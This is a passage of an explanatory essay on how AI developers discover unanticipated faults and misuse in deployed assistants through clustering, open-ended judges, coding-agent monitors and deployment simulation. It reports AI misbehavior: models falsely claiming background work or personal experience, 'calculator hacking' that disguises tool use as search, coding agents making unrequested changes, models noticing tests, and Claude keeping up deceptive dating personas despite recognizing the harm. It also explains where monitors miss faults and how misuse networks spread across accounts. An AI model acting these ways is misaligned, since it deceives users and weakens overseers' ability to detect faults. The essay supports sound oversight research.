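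Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) drop embeddings in *CALLIOPE*. They call the earlier approach "convoluted and lossy" because it converts detailed summaries into points in space and then has to reconstruct what the groups of points mean. In their system, Calliope, a language model writes a short summary and a few keywords for each conversation, proposes topics based on the most frequent keywords, and assigns each conversation to a topic or to none. The system then repeats the process within each topic and among the conversations that fitted none.

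That leftover pile should help with unusual uses, which k-means would force into the nearest cluster. But the topics still come from frequent keywords. At the strictest privacy setting no keywords survive, so the language model must propose topics from its general knowledge. Calliope is then using a list of categories written without looking at the data, which clustering was supposed to avoid. Work on private versions continues, and the experiments in *SHIP* (2026) cover five algorithms with formal guarantees, including Urania.

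### What Anthropic and Google run in 2026

Anthropic still uses Clio but now calls it Anthropic Insights. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which three outside groups used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. A Stanford group studied how people collaborate with Claude, and an Oxford group studied how they feel while using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at how much time coding agents save. The groups wrote their own questions but saw only the aggregated results. Some clusters described violations of Anthropic's policies, and the company normally passes aggregated data of this kind to its safety staff.

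The current tool combines clustering with predefined categories. Claude answers open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and the tool clusters the open-ended answers and counts the multiple-choice ones. Clusters differ between runs even on the same data, so Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence and clusters to understand what each category contains.

Anthropic's studies of the economy have used fixed lists from early on. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched millions of conversations to a US government database of occupations and tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced.

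Google has used Urania on real traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analyzed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used the Gemini assistant to create or edit images. They published results for about 800 clusters and, unlike Anthropic, stated a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations.

Their study examined ordinary use, and several of their choices would cause problems in a search for unknown unknowns. The researchers used Urania to generate an initial taxonomy, from which they settled on five broad categories, such as marketing and education. They removed conversations that were too unclear to classify or fitted none of the five, and used Urania to cluster the rest within each category. For recreational images, they kept only the clusters that matched trends they had already identified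 from news reports, social media and blog posts. If people had started using the image tools for something that nobody at Google or in the press had noticed, these filters could easily have removed it.

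## The case for AI judges that look for faults without a list

Clustering conversations by what users asked for would miss the assistant's false claim to have owned a garden hose. A third approach starts with an open-ended judge, a capable language model that reads each conversation and writes down what the assistant did wrong, if anything. A program then clusters the judge's answers.

The four invented conversations below come out differently under the two approaches.

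| What the user wanted | What the assistant did | What the judge writes |
|---|---|---|
| A review of a garden hose | Added that it had owned the hose for two summers | Claimed an experience it cannot have had |
| A review of a lawn sprinkler | Wrote the review | No fault |
| A restaurant for an anniversary | Recommended one where it "ate last spring" | Claimed an experience it cannot have had |
| A restaurant for a work lunch | Recommended one | No fault |

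Grouping the conversations by request puts the hose conversation with the sprinkler one and the two restaurant conversations together. If they are grouped by the judge's answer instead, the hose conversation joins the one about the anniversary dinner, and the two faultless conversations are set aside. An analyst would then see a cluster of false claims of personal experience without having listed that category in advance.

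In principle, looking for faults without a list is ordinary clustering with a different facet, "what did the assistant do wrong?" A small, cheap model can summarize a request, but spotting a fault is often much harder. It requires knowing what a good reply would have looked like, and sometimes working out that a claim is false without any way to check it.

### Starting from unhappy users

Sheahan applied this approach to ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Reasoning models first search past conversations for these cases. A judge then considers whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change. It quotes its evidence, describes the effect on the user, and scores the fault from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). Finally, models cluster and summarize the judge's diagnoses. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain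 a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec.

In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or the whole row. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data had gone. A grader that saw only the code, and not the user's report, might well have passed it, since deleting rows was a possible reading of the request.

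In another conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to do more, eight times in a row, until the user told it to stop. No single reply was bad on its own. In a third, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, increasingly frustrated, before ChatGPT admitted that it could not do the work. The judge had no list of ChatGPT's abilities, but inferred from the contradictory statements that the promises had been false.

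These are good examples of judges finding faults without being given a description of them, but at least one of the faults was already known. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists false claims of background work among the kinds of deception the company was monitoring. Sheahan also checked the method against known facts, and the judges' diagnoses reproduced differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had described on social media, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is useful evidence that the judges respond to real faults, but weaker evidence that they discover new ones, because Sheahan does not say which faults, if any, OpenAI first learned about this way.

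### What pleased users hide

A filter that doubles the chance of finding a violation still leaves most violations unread, unless a large share of conversations turn sour. Suppose that users' moods worsen in a share $q$ of conversations, and that these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation. The share of all violations that reaches the judge is then

$$\frac{2q}{2q + (1 - q)} = \frac{2q}{1 + q}.$$

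If $q$ is 10%, the judge sees about 18% of the violations. It would see half only if a third of all conversations went badly. Sheahan does not report $q$.

Low recall is tolerable when the aim is to discover that a fault exists. If ChatGPT makes the same mistake in a thousand conversations, the judge can miss 800 and still produce enough diagnoses to form a cluster. The filter is a bigger problem for faults that almost never upset anyone. The person who wanted a hose review may have liked the friendly line about the two summers. A user who gets a confident wrong answer and never checks it will leave satisfied, as will many users whom the assistant flatters. Someone who leaves after the first reply gives no reaction.

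The judges found some faults that users apparently had not noticed, but only in conversations that had gone badly, and ChatGPT's reply wasn't always the reason. The gift-card conversation described earlier passed the filter because the user's begging messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". In another case, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT gave increasingly forceful advice on how to do it. This broke a Model Spec rule that protects the girl, but the filter selected the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would respond. A calmer user could have received the same advice without triggering the filter.

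Dropping the filter and judging a random sample would avoid this bias. It would cost more because a capable model would have to reason about many conversations where nothing went wrong. If the judge saw only the latest reply, dropping the filter would also remove a source of evidence, as the Excel example shows.

### Can a judge recognize a fault that nobody described?

Sheahan tested the judges on a set of real conversations and deliberate attempts by people to make the models misbehave. Human experts had labeled how serious each fault was. The test combined precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score:

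$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a classifier with 80% recall and 20% precision has an F1 of 0.32. GPT-5 scored higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and o3 scored higher than its predecessor o1, because recall improved. GPT-5's severity scores were also closest to the experts', and letting a judge reason for longer helped a little. Sheahan concludes that o1, which OpenAI had released only about a year before, was not good enough for the job.

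That trend favors open-ended judging, since a better model improves the search without anyone rewriting a list. But faults were much more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so precision would be lower in real use. The scores also measure only how well a judge finds faults that experts can recognize. If the experts and the judge all missed a fault, the judge's "no fault" would count as correct.

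OpenAI came closer to testing for unknown unknowns with a monitor for its employees' coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs to complete a task. The monitor, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), assigns misbehavior to a category and scores its severity from 0 to 4. One category covers anything the others do not. To imitate a new kind of fault, OpenAI took labeled cases, removed each case's category, or nearly all the detail about it, from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases a score of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3.

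With its full instructions, the monitor gave a score of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as severity 3. A drop below 3 matters because OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts scored 3 or 4. The monitor would usually detect a fault that no category described, but would often score it below that range.

A later simulation gives an idea of how many tasks someone would have to read to check the lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports monitoring the model on 54,218 coding tasks. Thirty-four received a flag at severity 3 or higher. Another 13.6%, or about 7,400 tasks, received a flag at severity 1 or 2, mostly for things like overstated confidence. A new and serious fault that was scored too low would be among those 7,400.

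Clustering the flagged cases makes them easier to search. OpenAI did this when comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, grouping flagged cases by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. They showed, for example, that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own and started making changes when the user had only asked a question. A very unusual fault could still be among the remaining 13.6%, which fitted no group. OpenAI was also developing extra stages to show reviewers low-scoring cases that looked unusual.

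The removal test probably overstates how well the monitor would detect something truly new. Deleting a category from the instructions leaves the model's training intact, and a model trained on a lot of writing about software can still recognize that wiping someone's files without permission is bad. Truly new problems may include behavior that people have no reason to think wrong and that the judge's training gives it no basis to flag.

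### From a new fault to a forecast

Deployment simulation combines an open-ended audit for new faults with fixed graders that measure known faults before and after release. To test an unreleased model, Williams and colleagues choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

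The user never responds to the new reply, so the audit cannot use a reaction as evidence. It would have had to recognize the Excel macro as a mistake from the request and the code alone. The advantage is that the developer may find the fault before anyone loses data.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on twenty categories and about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after release but before looking at the real rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

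The simulation and OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, had nine kinds of disallowed content in common. Within these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but its lead is smaller, and ten cases is a tiny sample. Part of its advantage is that a large sample of ordinary conversations can show small changes that a short list of prompts misses. The simulation's one error was to predict that sexual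 content would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, when it rose.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them, so a predicted jump might be a real change or an error in the simulation.

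Most errors were modest. To treat overestimates and underestimates alike, the researchers divided the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}}, \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the source of the largest errors. The users' messages matched the real ones, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay or from chance. The replay accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that without its flaws, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

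Even the removal of private details may distort a replay. OpenAI suspected that it caused false alarms for fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 simulation.

Replays do have an advantage, which is that models seldom recognize them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it classified as tests 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. This matters for discovering faults as well as measuring them, because even the best judge would miss a new fault if the model detected the test and behaved well.

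Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on files and online services. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones would be unsafe, so another language model simulates their responses. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model had a copy of the original code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services.

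Outside auditors could use a version of the method to get a rough forecast of a model's faults without seeing any private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and got an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Suppose a user asks what a loan will cost over five years. The model does the calculation in the browser tool, then replies as though it had looked the answer up. Even if the number is correct, the reply deceives the user about where it came from, and the user may trust it more because it seems to rest on a source.

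Williams and colleagues class this "calculator hacking" as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model rewarded for consulting the web, for instance, could learn to open the browser even when it has nothing to look up. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. For comparison, GPT-5.4's most common fault, fabricating facts, occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies.

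Although this behavior was so common, some of the other methods would have had trouble finding it. Sums come up in conversations about loans, recipes and homework, so clustering by topic would have scattered the cases across many clusters. Users who received a correct number had no reason to be upset, so the sentiment filter would probably have missed most cases. And a taxonomy written before GPT-5.1 would have had no category for it.

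A broad category for deception might still have caught calculator hacking. In December 2025, OpenAI defined deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took, which would cover a false search. OpenAI used monitors to check the models' reasoning in large samples of traffic for several kinds of deception, including reward hacking and lies about tools. It found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's, with GPT-5 slightly above GPT-5.2. A several-fold rise from one model to the next strongly suggests that something is wrong, and calculator hacking may well have been common enough to affect the total.

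OpenAI researchers publicly described calculator hacking in December 2025, within weeks of GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues do not explain how the company first noticed it, so the case does not show that an open-ended audit outperformed a broad deception monitor. They claim that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies "would have surfaced" the behavior before release. OpenAI uses the same wording in one part of its announcement, but elsewhere writes that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", which sounds as if the audit found it at the time. The paper's wording is accurate, because the GPT-5.1 simulation was retrospective.

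Hindsight makes such a test easier. The researchers already knew what new fault the replies contained, which can affect how they write an audit's instructions or which of its findings they take seriously. Williams and colleagues define each of the twenty categories but describe the audit in a single sentence. They do not give its instructions, the number of possible faults it reported, or how many of those were false alarms. Calculator hacking may have been one of three suggestions or one of four hundred, and a busy team might have missed it in the longer list. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "limited positive evidence about sensitivity", because it rests on one fairly common behavior.

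OpenAI later tracked the behavior under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was the worst of the twenty. The simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay and the real ChatGPT. They suspect the main cause was the separate software they used to generate the replies, which they have since changed.

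An error like this can prevent discovery as well as spoil a forecast, because even a good judge cannot diagnose a fault that the simulation fails to reproduce. Suppose that calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4 and that the audit had covered 200,000 simulated replies. There would have been three or four examples at the simulated rate, compared with about 70 at the real rate. Three or four is below the ten examples at which Williams and colleagues assume their audit will notice a new behavior.

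### What later audits found

OpenAI has since looked for new faults in several models and has not reported another find like calculator hacking from these audits. Williams and colleagues found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and OpenAI found no new severe misalignment when it simulated GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an audit of simulated ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, which again found no new class of misaligned behavior and no calculator hacking. The absence of calculator hacking could be good news about the model, but the GPT-5.4 forecast is a reason for some caution about a low simulated rate of this fault.

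Checking the forecasts after release has also been hard to keep up. OpenAI changed the simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the model's real rates. It had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations in the updated simulation, and got a median error of 1.5 for misaligned behavior. This tests how realistic the replay is, but not how well OpenAI had forecast GPT-5.5's behavior before release.

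For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI expanded its misalignment categories for coding agents from 6 to 11 "to be more comprehensive". OpenAI does not say whether an audit suggested any of the additions. In the simulation, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the comparison with it is rough. On tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at that severity.

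OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company found through internal use. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods, and the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

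## What clustering found that Anthropic's classifiers had missed

The best-documented findings from clustering concern what people did with Claude, not how Claude behaved. In 2024, Anthropic's staff used Clio to find three groups of accounts breaking the company's rules. In the clearest case, each request complied with the rules on its own, and staff could see the violation only by looking at many accounts together.

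### Three networks of accounts

Tamkin and colleagues report that in late September 2024, Clio produced a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Website owners put such keywords in their pages to rank higher in search results, and many honest shops and marketing agencies ask for them. They write that none of the individual conversations violated Anthropic's Usage Policy, but the coordination did, because the accounts were automated and were working together to produce spam on the free version of Claude.

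A classifier that reads one conversation at a time had nothing to flag here. Suppose a million conversations include 5,000 keyword requests from honest marketers and 500 from a spam network. A classifier that flagged every keyword request would find all 500 spam requests, but only about 9% of its flags would be right. A more capable model would do no better, because a spammer and a marketer can send exactly the same request.

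The second network consisted of many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to engage Claude in sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the policy, so a classifier could have flagged it, but clustering added the evidence that the accounts were acting together. Anthropic removed them for that coordination rather than for the content, since it generally doesn't close an account over a single violation of this kind.

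Tamkin and colleagues give the least detail about the third case. A large amount of traffic from several accounts suggested violations of "certain policies", and staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. A reseller passes on requests from many customers, who presumably want many different things, so it isn't obvious why clustering by topic would group those requests together.

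In all three cases, authorized staff reviewed the cluster, investigated the accounts behind it, and removed them only after concluding that they had broken the rules. An honest marketer asking about the same topic could easily have landed in the keyword cluster. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts Anthropic removed, or how many other suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so readers can't calculate how precise the clusters were as leads.

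Search spam, explicit content and unauthorized resale are old problems that Anthropic's policies already prohibited. Tamkin and colleagues reasonably describe the spam as a novel form of coordinated misuse, but the policy had been written with coordinated abuse in mind. The three cases are good evidence that clustering can find known harms where a per-conversation classifier cannot detect them, but weaker evidence that it finds harms nobody had imagined.

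### Could simpler tools have found the same networks?

Tamkin and colleagues don't say which of the networks simple text matching would have missed, and they don't report trying any other tool on the same traffic.

A program that looks for identical text fails as soon as a spammer changes a word. Comparing runs of five consecutive words allows for small edits. A 300-word prompt contains 296 such runs, and replacing ten words breaks at most 50 of them, so at least 83% would still match. If the role-play prompt was long and the accounts changed only a few details, this method, which needs little computation, might well have found it. Short keyword requests are harder to match this way because a ten-word request has only six runs, and replacing one word in the middle breaks five of them.

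Users can avoid per-account limits by adding accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi sent Claude more than 400,000 requests over 20 days to produce training data for its own models. It used more than 1,500 accounts, an average of about 13 requests per account per day. A limit low enough to stop that would also have stopped many ordinary users.

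Links between accounts are a more serious alternative. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the companies partly through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic uses similar data to find networks that resell access, so account links could plausibly have exposed the resellers of 2024. The spam accounts used the free version and may have had no payment details to compare, but addresses and timing could still have exposed them.

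Linked accounts aren't necessarily working together. Students at one university may share an internet address, for example, so somebody still has to find out what the accounts are doing. A cluster shows this, but not whether the accounts have a common owner. Operators can also make both methods less effective. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The unrelated requests would disguise the network's behavior and scatter its traffic across many topic clusters.

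The distillation campaigns also show that a predefined detector can work across many conversations. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest users write similar prompts, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It has since built classifiers and other systems that look for such patterns across its traffic.

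The classifiers missed the keyword spam because they scored conversations one at a time, not just because they worked from a predefined list. A detector that can compare accounts could use "many accounts requesting keywords on one topic" as a category, but someone would have to think of it beforehand. Clustering didn't require that.

### Computer use and the 2024 elections

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems on two occasions when it thought they were likely. Both searches began with a predefined filter.

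In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could control a computer's desktop. Claude first picked out conversations in which it had done so, and staff then ran Clio on a large sample of them. This filter limited the search to one new ability but not to particular uses of it, so unforeseen misuse could still appear. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped staff refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but they don't name any harm that the search revealed.

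For the same launch, Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization, which summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. Like clustering, it examines many interactions together and can expose patterns such as the click fraud mentioned earlier. The computer-use monitoring therefore did not depend on clustering alone.

The election search covered only conversations that Claude had identified as being about US politics or voting. This filter was useful because election conversations were rare. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. At 1%, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,000 on elections. With 100 conversations per cluster, that would make ten clusters, too few to separate a small deceptive campaign from people asking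 how to register to vote. By filtering a larger pool first, Anthropic could cluster 100,000 election conversations into about a thousand groups.

Most of the clusters covered harmless uses, such as explaining the US political system. Some led staff to run Clio again, read a limited amount of text, and remove accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as producing campaign material. The Usage Policy already prohibited this, so clustering helped staff find violations of an existing rule, as it had with the spam.

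The search also misses anything the filter excludes. Someone preparing a covert campaign might ask for 200 biographies of invented people without mentioning politics, and the request would not reach Clio. In a later case, Anthropic found that an operator in Kenya had used Claude to write batches of 50 political tweets that looked like spontaneous public comment, and had used the same template to promote retail brands. A filter for politics would have left out the retail half of the operation.

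### Where Claude and the classifiers disagreed

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5, where 5 meant most likely to be concerning. For every cluster, Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. They measured the agreement with Pearson's correlation,

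$$r = \frac{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})(y_j - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $x_j$ is the share flagged in cluster $j$, $y_j$ is its average concern score, and the bars mark averages over all clusters. A value of 1 would mean that the two measures rose together along a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The result was 0.71. Squaring it gives about 0.5, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. That leaves plenty of disagreement to examine.

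Clusters with many flags but low concern scores pointed to false alarms. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because a résumé is full of personal details and the policy bans tracking people. They also flagged programming questions related to security, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. The last mistake is understandable, since a character sheet may list a weapon's damage and the best way to increase it.

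Clusters with high concern scores but few flagged conversations pointed to content the classifiers had missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about "unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

The title of the role-play cluster describes what its conversations had in common, and some of them may have stayed within the rules. The 69% figure is therefore not necessarily the share of violations that the classifiers missed. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic ran other classifiers that were not part of this comparison, and that Claude may have refused requests that no classifier flagged. These figures concern the detection of risky conversations and don't show how often Claude produced prohibited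 text.

The comparison also depends on the concern score being accurate, because Tamkin and colleagues treated it as the truth. They had checked it against human ratings on 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84, which means that Claude and the human reviewers ranked the conversations similarly. But half of those conversations came from a pool that Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged, and ranking most of these above most of the ordinary ones is enough to produce a fairly high correlation. The other 100 were random conversations, which probably included very few violations that the classifiers had missed, so the check provides little evidence about the score's accuracy on those.

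It is easy to agree with Claude over the classifiers about the résumés. The role-play cluster is harder to judge, and someone would have to read a sample and apply the policy to each conversation. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers both made. Each keyword spam request, for example, looked harmless, so it would probably have received a low concern score and no flag, and its cluster would have looked ordinary.

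Averages can hide problems too. If 98 conversations in a cluster score 1 and two score 5, the cluster's average is 1.08. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with averages below 1.75 off their published chart to keep it readable, so this cluster would not have appeared on it.

Unlike the spam, the translated explicit content was visible in single conversations. Claude noticed it by reading them one at a time, much as an open-ended judge would. Anthropic could have found the same misses without clustering, by having staff read conversations on which Claude and the classifiers disagreed. Clustering made the disagreements easier to interpret, because engineers can see from a group of unflagged translations that the classifier has a gap and roughly where it is, while a single one could be an accident.

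### How Anthropic found later operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) names Clio, the company's clustering tool, along with hierarchical summarization and classifiers, as tools that helped it detect and investigate several operations. One operation used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake social media accounts should like, share or comment on posts. Another used Claude to polish the English of fraudulent messages to job seekers. Anthropic doesn't say which tool first detected each operation.

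The September 2026 report is much longer and doesn't mention Clio. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine campaigns to influence public opinion. Anthropic says it explains how it found each campaign, but most of the explanations are only a few words long.

| How Anthropic describes the discovery | Influence operations |
|---|---|
| Tip from outside | Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic; political tweets in Kenya |
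| "Internal detections" | Election platform aimed at Malaysia; newsroom work for Russian state media |
| Its own investigations | About 70 fake news sites run from France; planning for Iranian state bodies; fake news in Bangladesh; impersonation of an Iranian activist; campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood |

The first tip came from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the second from OpenAI, which had seen a banned user return to its service. In the other seven cases, the descriptions could fit almost any detection method. An "internal detection" might be a classifier's flag, a suspicious cluster or a match with a known account, and calling a case an investigation doesn't show what prompted it. It's therefore unclear from the report whether clustering or classifiers found more of these operations. The cases also aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic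 chose them as its most notable and novel.

In one case in the report, from May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The request's connection to a military research institute worried staff, who investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The developers had also set up the platform to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The classifier had flagged single exchanges, and staff found the wider pattern by following them up.

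Other operations left much less evidence in each conversation for a classifier to detect. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps told users that the people they met were real. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic writes that the deception was not visible within any exchange. But in a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character. Claude's decision to continue was a fault in the model, separate from the studio's misuse. A monitor that read Claude's reasoning might have caught those conversations, and a few would be enough to start an investigation. Anthropic doesn't say how it first found the studio.

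In another case, a buyer in Moscow used Claude to help buy goods with military uses through intermediaries in other countries. The buyer's price inquiries and supplier searches looked ordinary individually, which Anthropic says makes this kind of misuse particularly hard to identify. Topic clustering might not have helped much either, because thousands of honest companies ask for the same things.

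Staff can also search by who the users are rather than by what they ask for. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search needed a list of institutions instead of a list of harmful requests, so it would miss anyone who successfully hid their affiliation.

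Anthropic's larger totals aren't broken down by method either. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and says it found them through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations, but doesn't say how many came from each. For elections in 2026, Anthropic says classifiers look for signs of individual violations while a threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse.

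After uncovering several of the influence operations, Anthropic built automated detectors for the behavior it had found. Future reports may therefore credit predefined detectors with patterns that people first discovered some other way.

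## Emotional reliance, delusion and flattery: which method noticed, and when

Emotional harms are easier for outsiders to date than spam networks. Most evidence of a spam network stays inside the company, so outsiders can rarely check when the company could first have noticed it. But if a chatbot assures someone that he is a prophet, his family, doctors and journalists may notice, and outsiders can compare their accounts with what the companies' own searches found.

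Emotional reliance, flattery and delusion overlap. Emotional reliance starts with the user, who turns to the assistant in place of other people, although the model can encourage it. Flattery, or sycophancy, as researchers call it, is a fault in the model, which agrees with users or praises them when it shouldn't. In a delusional spiral, the user states a false belief, the model confirms it, and the user builds on the confirmation.

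### OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues

OpenAI began measuring emotional reliance before it became a public controversy. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a voice mode for ChatGPT that sighed and paused for breath. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that outside testers told the voice mode "I'll miss you" when their testing ended. The voice mode led OpenAI to work with MIT researchers on its first study of users' emotional attachment.

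*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 classifiers built by prompting a language model. Five detect broad themes in a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the model. The other twenty detect narrower cues. Twelve examine the user's messages, six examine the assistant's, and two examine an exchange between them. One detects whether the assistant used a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". To save computing, a narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one returned a positive result.

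The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of voice mode users with heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The closer analysis covered only the heavy users who spoke mostly English, about 6,000 people. For most of them, a typical classifier flagged fewer than 1% of their conversations. For the top tenth, the classifiers flagged conversations regularly, and for a few people they flagged more than half of their conversations.

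An average over all conversations would have hidden this small group. Phang and colleagues found it by linking each conversation to an account, which also let them follow people over time. A survey provided an outside check, as users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often.

The second half of the study was a randomized trial. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, and lonely people may have chosen to spend more, so the trial can't show that longer use caused these outcomes.

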